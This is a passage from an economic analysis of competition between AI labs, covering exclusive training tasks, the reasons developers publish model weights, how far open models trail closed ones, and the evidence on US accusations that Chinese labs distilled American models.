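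It also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks a model could solve at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A weaker model never solves the hardest tasks, so its developer may still need to buy human solutions where the leading lab can generate its own.

### Does private data put a lab ahead?

Nobody can rank labs by how much private data they have, because labs don't disclose it. The companies that scored highest for openness about data acquisition (IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer) are not at the frontier, but this is weak evidence about whether secrecy helps, because all three sell mainly to businesses, and companies that do so tended to be more open.

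Private data has not given any lab a long lead, since rivals have usually caught up within months. But those rivals may have used private data to catch up. Chinese labs buy it too, and their suppliers are growing quickly. UniPat, a Chinese data company less than a year old, was reportedly discussing a valuation of $2.5 billion in September 2026, with Alibaba and Tencent among the possible investors. Followers may also train on a leader's outputs, with or without permission.

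The effect of private tasks is hard to separate from the effect of chips. Kourabi and Patel (2026) attribute major recent capability gains to labs using more compute for reinforcement learning. But labs need tasks to use that compute on, and Barber and Denain warn that much of it could be wasted if the tasks aren't good and varied. They cite an estimate that labs spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training, which is more than most tasks cost to buy.

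This comparison also suggests how long private tasks can protect a lead. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the year from September 2025. A rival that can afford frontier amounts of compute could probably afford a similar collection. It would need more time to get enough good tasks written and checked than to pay for them, since suppliers described maintaining quality at scale as their main bottleneck.

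The loss of web text has had little measurable effect so far. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used a model to grade the educational quality of FineWeb text and found that the share good enough for FineWeb-Edu rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. But the share from news outlets with a strong record of factual reporting fell from 0.46% in the 2020 release to 0.26% in the 2025 release. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti didn't train models on the different releases, so the effect on capability is unknown.

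### How this bears on Jones and Tonetti's prediction

The premium for exclusive tasks fits Jones and Tonetti's prediction, because it means labs will pay to keep useful data from their rivals. It can't show whether labs do this because they fear being replaced or simply because they want higher profits, and it can't show that they share too little data.

The market for tasks also differs from the one in the model because task suppliers can promise their data to a single buyer, which the model's consumers can't do. Still, the outside suppliers who own many of the tasks would sell each one several times, much as consumers would if they owned their data.

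A rough calculation shows what it would take to match the model's figures. Suppose a lab buys all its tasks, and exclusive tasks cost 4.5 times as much as the others but are otherwise alike. If the lab splits its budget evenly between the two kinds, only 18% of its tasks will be exclusive. The table's other rows use the shares that the planner and the firms choose in the model's baseline.

| Share of tasks open to rivals | Share of budget spent on exclusive tasks |
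|---|---|
| 82% | 50% |
| 56% (the planner's choice) | 78% |
| 13% (the firms' choice) | 97% |

On these assumptions, a lab would have to spend more than three-quarters of its task budget on exclusive deals before it withheld more than the planner would. The threshold would be lower if the calculation included tasks that labs write themselves and user conversations, which labs may not sell at all. Barber and Denain's interviews provide the price ratio but not how labs split their budgets between exclusive and non-exclusive deals. A large supplier such as Mercor could work out much of that split from its own contracts.

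## Why some developers publish their weights, and what rivals gain

Labs that pay four or five times the normal price to keep a training task exclusive are withholding data much as the firms in Jones and Tonetti's model do. Yet Moonshot AI, Meta and Amazon have published the weights of large models that were very expensive to make. Anyone, including the developer's closest competitors, can download a copy, and the developer can't take it back. Publishing makes commercial sense only if the developer gains something worth more than the exclusivity it gives up.

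### What a developer gets back

One possible return is higher sales of a complement, a product that people buy more of when the model is free. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for coding and office work, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) explains that customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. Amazon also rents out computers and designs chips, and customers who download the weights do not get the speed of the "Turbo" version that runs on those chips. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, reports that Turbo produces 2,200 tokens per second, compared with just over 400 for Amazon's standard service.

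Moonshot had the opposite problem. Demand for Kimi K3 had outgrown its chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, points out that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's infrastructure. Companies that host K3 supply the chips, and in August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from it, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *Kimi也要“入关”了？* (2026). Some smaller cloud companies had already signed similar deals, but the talks with the three larger companies were at an early stage.

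At Moonshot's list price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would earn it $4.50 without using any of its own chips. If Moonshot served those tokens itself, it would receive the full $15 but have to pay for the computing. The share is therefore the better deal if serving costs more than $10.50 per million tokens, or if Moonshot has no chips to spare. K3's weights are only partly free, since the licence requires large hosts to negotiate.

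Outsiders may also improve a published model. Mladenovic and colleagues list bug fixes and technical extensions among the benefits, along with a better reputation, which helps with recruitment. Alibaba's Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models that other people have built on Qwen (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Both counts are large, but they measure popularity better than they measure help, because a hospital that adapts Qwen to its own records may send nothing useful back to Alibaba.

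Publishing weights can also put pressure on a leader's prices. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes the fear that cheap open models could turn AI models into a commodity, with disastrous effects on the frontier labs' margins. Lower prices do less harm to a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, so a fall in the price of AI hurts it much less than it hurts OpenAI or Anthropic, which mainly sell access to models.

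Zuckerberg gives a political reason instead, arguing in *The Future is for Everyone* that superintelligence should be distributed widely rather than controlled by a few institutions. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) also reports him saying that most other labs build AI for institutions and that if they lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals". He may well believe this, but publishing weights also suits Meta, which has struggled to keep up with those labs.

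Governments have their own reasons to want open models. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg asked for lower US barriers to open models to help them compete with Chinese ones. In China, the state-run Global Times presented Qwen's 3 billion downloads in six months as proof that Chinese models were spreading despite American export controls. Over the same period, Google's open models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million. The coverage suggests that Chinese officials welcome the releases, but it isn't evidence that they ordered them.

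### Why a lab that is behind has more reason to publish

Mladenovic and colleagues leave out hosting revenue and politics and ask when publishing would help a lab in a race. A lab's position is its scientific progress, and its payoff is its own position minus that of its best rival. If a lab publishes, its position rises because of outside help, while each rival's position rises because of what it learns. The lab's payoff therefore changes by:

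own gain − rise in the best rival's position

The lab publishes if this is positive. Suppose labs A, B and C start at 100, 90 and 60, and each would gain 3 from publishing its own model. The rivals' gains are also invented, and they are small when a weaker lab publishes because a stronger lab has less to learn from a weaker one.

| Who publishes | A's position | B's position | C's position | Publisher's payoff, before and after |
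|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 90 | 60 | – |
| Only A | 103 | 98 | 80 | 10, then 5 |
| Only B | 104 | 93 | 75 | −10, then −11 |
| Only C | 101 | 92 | 63 | −40, then −38 |

Only C benefits from publishing. Its best rival, A, learns almost nothing from a model so far behind its own. A's best rival, B, would learn a lot from A's model. Once C has published, A and B still do better by keeping their models closed, so the outcome is stable.

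C gains from publishing because its model is of little use to A, not simply because C is behind. If C had invented a training method that A lacked and could use to gain 5, C's payoff would fall by 2, and C would do better to keep the method secret. Publishing weights but not the method used to train them may therefore suit a weaker lab, since it attracts users without teaching the leader much.

Mladenovic and colleagues also allow for partial openness, such as publishing weights but not data. Suppose C started at 85 instead of 60, and that full openness by A would raise A by 3, B by 2 and C by 10. As A opens up, it first extends its lead over B, its best rival. But C rises faster and draws level with B at 62.5% openness. Beyond that point C would be A's best rival and would gain more than A from further openness, so A stops there. Its payoff is then 10.6, compared with 10 if it publishes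 nothing and 8 if it publishes everything.

With only two labs, as in the earlier illustration at *w* = 1, the payoffs add up to zero whatever the labs share. Suppose A is at 100 and B at 90, and B publishes a model that raises B by 3 and A by 1. B's payoff improves from −10 to −8, while A's falls from 10 to 8. Both labs have made progress, and users may be better off. But B published to narrow A's lead, so openness here is a way of competing and leaves the two labs as opposed as before.

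Three labs can gain or lose together, but they may still miss most of the possible progress. In the first example, their positions add up to 250 if nobody publishes, 256 if only C does and 309 if all three do. Mladenovic and colleagues define social welfare as this total, and one of their corollaries implies that a stable outcome maximises it. The example shows that this is wrong, because the stable outcome, in which only C publishes, adds just 6 of the possible 59. Each lab treats its best rival's gain from its publication as a loss, although that gain adds to the total.

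The model also has no empirical estimates of what a lab or its rivals gain when the lab publishes its weights. It explains why a lab that is losing a race might open its weights, but a company that is behind may care mainly about revenue.

### When customers build up experience with a model

Xu and colleagues study an established developer that cares about revenue and keeping its customers. The developer sets a fee for its model and a level of openness, meaning how much information, how many tools and what rights it provides. A second company, the deployer, pays to adapt the model for its own product. Later, a rival developer offers another model, and the deployer can switch.

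Openness makes the first model easier to adapt, so the deployer uses it more and gains experience that makes it easier to keep using. But the deployer can also reuse published tools and configurations with the rival's model, which makes switching easier.

An invented example without fees shows the conflict. A deployer would spend 10 to adapt the established developer's next model and 12 to adapt the rival's. Experience saves the deployer 3 if it stays, so staying costs 7. If published tools save it 7 on the rival's model, switching costs 5 and the deployer leaves. If the developer publishes less and the tools save 4, switching costs 8 and the deployer stays. If experience saved 5 instead of 3, staying would cost 5. The developer could then publish enough to save the deployer 6 on the rival's model, which would make switching cost 6, and still keep the deployer.

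Xu and colleagues find conditions under which openness first falls and then rises as experience becomes more valuable:

| Value of the deployer's experience | Openness | Fee | What the deployer does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Full | High | Switches to the rival |
| Medium | Restricted | High | Stays |
| High | Greater, but still partial | Low | Stays |

When experience is worth little, the developer can't keep the customer cheaply, so it earns what it can before the customer leaves. Kimi K3 looks a little like this case, since its weights are public, its price is fairly high and many of its users can switch easily. The comparison is loose, though, because openness in the theoretical model covers more than weights.

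A law that requires full openness can backfire when experience is valuable. The developer was charging a low fee because it expected to keep the deployer as a customer, but full openness makes the rival's model so attractive that the deployer will switch. The developer therefore raises its fee, and the deployer may adapt the model less than before, even though adapting it has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" if the early loss to society exceeds the later benefit of easier switching. The trap can disappear if deployers can take their experience with them to another model.

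In this theory, the experience belongs to the deployer, and the developer's base model doesn't improve. Real developers also hope to learn from how customers use their models, and publishing the weights makes that harder. A bank that runs K3 on its own machines doesn't have to tell Moonshot how it uses the model. Moonshot's talks with the cloud companies covered which usage data it would receive, according to 华尔街见闻's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. A developer that depends heavily on such data has a reason to keep its weights closed or to ask hosts to share it.

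### Who publishes, and who has stopped

Meta made open weights a serious alternative with its Llama models, including the very large Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, which unsettled investors in chip companies. Cloutier and colleagues think R1 attracted more attention than paying work. They rate Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 much higher because they judge both capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

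By late 2026, some companies had changed course:

| Developer | Weights published | Weights kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 (July 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Its first Kimi models |
| Amazon | Ergo (December 2026) | Its Nova models (from December 2024) |
| Meta | Llama models through 2025, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | The first Muse Spark (April 2026) |
| Alibaba | Earlier Qwen flagships | Qwen4-Max (November 2026) |
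| OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) | Its flagship models |

Meta returned to publishing weights under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that still lets many developers use the model for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Alibaba moved away from publishing weights. In August it promised to publish the weights of its new flagship the following week, according to Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*. Three months later it kept the weights of its next flagship closed, as Stan (2026) reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

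Meta and Amazon fit the prediction that labs behind the leaders will publish. Alibaba doesn't fit it as well, because Qwen4-Max was not clearly in front. In Alibaba's own charts, it scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 59.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1.

Complementary products don't explain the difference either, since Alibaba and Amazon both run large cloud businesses. Alibaba may expect foreign customers to run open Qwen models on American clouds, which would leave it with little hosting revenue from them. Or it may want to charge for a popular model now that developers are used to Qwen. Its decision shows that a company can stop publishing its weights after years of doing so, even while it is still behind.

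### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the test. Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) takes an open model's score on Artificial Analysis' Progress Index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched it. The other estimates in the table also measure the gap in time, but they use different tests.

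| Measure | When | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Progress Index, best US open model (Ergo) | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Epoch AI's general capability index, average gap | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks that models can complete | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, best open model (GLM 5.3) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

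The September figures come from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The cybersecurity estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported it in *The Epoch Brief* in October.

The lags Raschka measures keep growing between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later. Lags on release day show no clear trend, with Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind, R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

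The method can also understate how far open models lag. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 until a new one reaches 340. An open model that scores 301 gets the same lag as one that scores 339, because the new closed model was the first to pass both scores. Labs may also have better models that they haven't released, which would put open models further behind than a comparison with released models shows.

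In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line from another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would close on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not take the forecast too seriously, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

Mozilla's data on task length could lead readers to a similar mistake. The length of tasks that closed models can complete was doubling every 5.5 months, so their 4.4-month lead meant they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2 raised to the power 4.4/5.5). For open models, the length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Dborin's forecast is a good reason not to count on that.

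Amazon's tests suggest that the gap between open and closed models is widest on long and difficult work. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 75.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, the best open model, Ergo, scored 20.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 72.6. Amazon ran both tests itself, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lead of closed models over its own.

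A customer with ordinary coding work may therefore see no gap, while a rival lab that wants an AI system to run research projects for days would see a large one.

### What a rival can do with the weights

A company with a copy of the weights can run the model if it has suitable hardware. It can also adapt the model by training it further on its own data, and study the model's design. But it learns only a limited amount from this. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full data recipe that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

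| What a rival wants to do | What it gets from the weights | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | The whole model | Chips and electricity |
| Adapt it to a product | A trained starting point | Its own data, tests and engineers |
| Learn how to build a better one | The design and some clues about training | Training data, tasks and methods |
| Serve millions of customers | A model to serve | A great many chips and the software to run them well |

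Running a model for one person is much easier than running it for the public. Meta says two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers can hold all 816 billion parameters of Muse Spark Open. But the American cloud company DigitalOcean had to choose hardware, tune its software and check the results against Moonshot's benchmarks before it could sell access to Kimi K3, 华尔街见闻 reports. In Mozilla's survey of developers, high infrastructure or computing costs were the most common complaint about open models, and teams got open models into finished products less often than closed ones.

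American and Chinese companies have used each other's weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek made smaller versions of R1 by training existing Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. In February 2025, IBM added two of the Llama-based versions to watsonx, its AI platform for businesses.

The flow of open models from China to the United States has since grown. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter by tokens had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those, according to Mozilla. The same month, IBM agreed to a $240 million deal with Together AI, an American company that hosts DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax models. Fireworks, another American host of open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI's service for developers was handling half as much at the end of March.

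American companies that host Chinese open-weight models earn money from them, and their customers get cheaper AI. The leading American labs gain less, because they already have better models and may lose sales to the hosts. The benefits of a Chinese release therefore don't all go to one side of the competition between the two countries. Even so, in July 2026 *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) described growing concern in Washington about the spread of Chinese models.

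Companies that build on an open model still depend on its developer for the next one. A business that built its product on an earlier Qwen flagship can keep running its copy indefinitely, but to use Qwen4-Max, it has to buy access from Alibaba at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

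## How capabilities reach rivals without permission, and how fast

Alibaba can keep the weights of Qwen4-Max private, but competitors can pay for access and learn from the model's answers. A lab also reveals some of what it knows whenever it publishes a paper, launches a product or loses an employee. Rivals therefore gain its capabilities over time, and the faster they do, the less its lead is worth.

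| Channel | What the rival gains | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | Answers and worked solutions | The weights, and anything the model won't produce |
| Staff moves | Methods people remember, including what didn't work | Code, data and weights |
| Products and papers | Proof that something is possible, and hints about how | Most of the details |
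| Theft of documents or code | Methods in detail | The trained model |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | The data and methods for building the next one |

Staff moves help leading labs as well as followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller labs such as France's Mistral AI, but others have moved in the opposite direction, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Junior research scientists tend to earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, so the richest labs may gain as much from staff moves as they lose.

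A product can help rivals even if it reveals little about how it works, because it shows that a line of research can succeed. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. A small academic team that knew only its outlines came close to reproducing it within seven months, scoring about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other labs had reasoning models within months. Epoch AI heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

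Stealing weights would transfer the most capability at once, including abilities that the developer's filters keep from customers. A file as large as Kimi K3's weights is hard to move unnoticed, whereas a description of a training method fits in an email. A stolen model also becomes outdated, so the thief would soon have to steal another or learn to build one.

### What distillation can transfer

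In its original sense, distillation means training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only its text, not these probabilities. As Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, most people now use the word more loosely to mean training a model on outputs collected from a stronger one.

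A model can learn far more from another model's worked solutions than from final answers alone. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a Llama model with 3 billion parameters solved under 1% of a set of school maths problems before training and 3% after training on questions and final answers. After training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models, it solved 52% to 55%. Worked solutions helped much less on a harder set, raising the score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

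Distillation can also be cheap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of examples to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, that much text would cost about $60,000.

But the student is usually weaker than its teacher, especially if it is much smaller. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters distilled from it scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

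Long tasks cause a different problem. Taboga points out that a student learns the teacher's answers without learning how the teacher recovers from mistakes. A student that makes an error on 1% of steps and can't recover from any of them will finish a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it could recover from half of those errors, it would finish 61% of the time.

This limit applies mainly to copying answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that Chinese labs also used its model Claude to grade other models' work and may have used it to write tasks for reinforcement learning. A student model trained on such tasks can learn by trial and error to recover from its mistakes, but its developer needs the chips and software to run that training. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a lab get several times as much out of its compute,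 but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

### The accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. That month, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives.

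Anthropic later attributed a larger campaign, with 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the US policy group SCSP, counts at least 44.8 million exchanges across the four companies. All of these counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

In July, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic*). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) puts Fable 5's arrival in June, which would give Moonshot a little longer.

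Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly on Fable's outputs. It doesn't rule out that Moonshot added some in a last stage of training, and it doesn't cover earlier Claude models. According to Taboga, Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data in K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations.

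The US government repeated the accusation more broadly in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

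Some of the advisory's details don't fit together. The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, according to Epoch AI. R1 came out in January 2025, with an update in May. DeepSeek may have used the later models for later versions of V3. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems make the advisory weaker evidence about what went into any particular model, but they don't refute the accusation.

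At private talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials had already warned Chinese officials that some of the collection could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters revealed the exchange in November, in a story AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

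Reuters had also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In another, Alibaba researchers generated training material with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the government documents, officials encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they don't tell companies to distil American models. The review shows that the practice is common and that researchers often describe it openly, but it can't establish how much of a model like K3 came from it.

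### Main reason or one factor?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Kimi K3's strengths and weaknesses give the first reading some support. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a rival model can learn little about it from Claude's public outputs. If K3 got most of its ability from Claude, it should be strong at ordinary coding and weak at hacking.

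*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testing institutes, compared K3 with the leading US models on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. The US models averaged 76.2% and K3 averaged 32.2%. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 did so in none. The Decoder reported these results in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

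There are other explanations, though. Moonshot may have trained less on hacking because its customers want coding help. Hacking tasks may also be harder to learn without a lot of compute. A better test would compare two equally difficult skills, one that American providers block and one they allow, across several Chinese models.

The history of the gap fits the second reading better. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's capability index show the gap between the best US and Chinese models falling from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. It then grew to 9 by November 2025, while the campaigns continued, according to the US agencies. A later comparison of Fable 5 with K3 puts the gap at 5 points. The gap didn't reliably shrink with more distillation, although it might have grown more without it. SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't establish causation.

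K3 also beat Fable 5 in front-end coding tests run by Arena, a company that compares models. A model trained only to imitate Fable 5 would be unlikely to outperform it, so the result is evidence that something else contributed to K3's performance. It isn't evidence against distillation, because Moonshot could have trained K3 on the outputs of several models, or added its own reinforcement learning.

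A White House official said that, in addition to distillation, Moonshot had used Nvidia chips that US rules ban it from having. Nvidia's chief executive disputed the claim about the chips (Stan, 2026, *White House*). If the official was right, some of the progress credited to distillation came from compute.

The clearest evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without American outputs. Moonshot could run that experiment on K3, but outsiders can do it only with smaller models. A complete loss of access would also provide evidence, because if distillation is the main driver, Chinese labs should fall further behind with each American release after the cutoff. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill?* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs more than big technology companies with their own data. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*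 (2026) likewise argues that a cutoff wouldn't greatly hamper Chinese labs.

Even a cutoff would be hard to interpret, because open models can now serve as teachers too. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects this trend to continue and notes that it removes the need to use Claude or GPT. Open models also help Western labs in this way. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 early in fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

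Distillation looks like an important shortcut, particularly in the later stages of training, but the evidence so far that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed is weak.

### Measuring a lead in months

The simplest way to measure exclusivity is to pick a score and count the time until a rival reaches it. Even this can give quite different answers for the same two developers. *How far behind are open models?* reports that DeepSeek's R1 matched o1-preview, the first version of o1, on one benchmark after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues averaged several tests and found a lag of 8.5 months, because only the updated R1 of May 2025 reached o1-preview's level on that average.

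A rival's score rarely matches one of the leader's exactly, which adds another source of error. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 140 in January and one that scores 150 in May, and a rival releases one that scores 145 in September. The rival is eight months behind counting from the January model and four months behind counting from the May model. Drawing a straight line between the leader's two scores gives a lag of six months. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* recommends fitting lines for this reason.

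Developers can also prepare for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found, using 17 benchmarks, that open models trail closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones. A lead measured only on public tests may therefore look half as long as it is.

Part of the lead is also hidden while models remain unreleased. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay before Fable's release at 114 days, if Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February. With a 114-day delay, a rival that matched the model four months after its release would be almost eight months behind, or less than six if it had held its own model back for two months.

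Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. On Epoch AI's index, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI, the US testing institute, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. *On Kimi K3* gives a median guess of six months for Kimi K3, while a researcher quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* thought the gap had shrunk to weeks.

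A follower takes longer to learn a new method than a leading lab takes to improve on a rival's latest model. The first three rows below, from The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, show how long models kept first place on Epoch AI's index. The rest come from Cloutier and colleagues, who measured how long open models took to match the models that began the era of reasoning or the era of agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools).

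| What others had to match or beat | Time |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, first place on the index | About a year |
| o1, first place on the index | Just over 3 months |
| The median top model since February 2024 | About 7 weeks |
| o1-preview, reasoning tests | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, agent tests | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2, agent tests | 6 months |

The seven-week figure mostly reflects competition between labs that already know the main methods, so it is little help in estimating how long a secret method would stay secret. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time for new methods halves with each era. Opus 4.5 roughly fits that pattern, but for GPT-5.2 the time fell by less than a third.

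A lead that stays constant in months can still grow in capability if progress speeds up. The average four-month lag of open models in early 2026 equaled 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*.

### How leaders respond

Labs can hide a model's reasoning and show customers a summary or only the answer. In *The Distillation Game*, student models trained on summaries learned less than those trained on full reasoning, but still learned something. This defence also affects customers, who lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

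Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and has tightened its checks on some kinds of account. It also shares technical signs of distillation with other labs. Companies that compete for the same customers are cooperating to keep others out, much like the two labs in the earlier illustration that shared with each other and excluded a third.

The US agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less. Anthropic is developing safeguards with a similar aim and wants to avoid making the product worse for legitimate customers. A paying customer wrongly suspected of distillation could still get a worse answer and have no way of knowing it.

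Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model the contest between a leader and a follower that buys the leader's outputs to train on. The follower's quality depends on *n*, the number of tokens it buys:

quality = *q* − *k*/*n*^*t*

Here *q* is the best quality the follower can reach (always below the leader's), *k* is how much it loses by having few tokens, and *t* is how fast it learns. With invented values of *q* = 9, *k* = 4 and *t* = 0.5, a defence that stops three-quarters of the distillation, cutting the follower's tokens from 64 units to 16, lowers its quality from 8.5 to 8, a drop of only about 6%.

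In the model, each user values quality at some rate *s* and picks the product with the higher *s* × quality − price, or buys nothing if that is negative for both. If *s* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the leader charges 5 for a quality of 10, half of all users buy. If a follower enters with a quality of 8 for 3.5, the leader keeps 25% of all users and the follower gets 31%. Of those 31 points, 25 are the leader's former customers and 6 are people who previously bought nothing. The entry is mostly business stealing, but the follower's customers are all better off.

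Sen and colleagues show that when the leader's price is low, raising it makes the follower distil more, because the follower needs a better model to attract users. Above some threshold, raising the price makes the follower distil less, because it can win customers just by being cheaper.

If the leader can detect distillation reliably, a large enough penalty always stops it, but users then lose the benefit of competition. Suing is also difficult in practice, because distillation isn't illegal in itself. A lab would probably have to argue that the follower broke its terms of use, and then collect damages from a company in another country. When detection is unreliable, Sen and colleagues suggest that the leader distil its own model and sell the cheaper version. Frontier labs already do this routinely, and it preserves some of the competition.

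Labs can also keep their best models for themselves or selected customers. Epoch AI expects this could make it hard for followers to keep up through distillation. Restricting access wouldn't stop staff from leaving, and it would make the weights more valuable to steal, so the lab would need tighter security.

### Does leakage calm the race?

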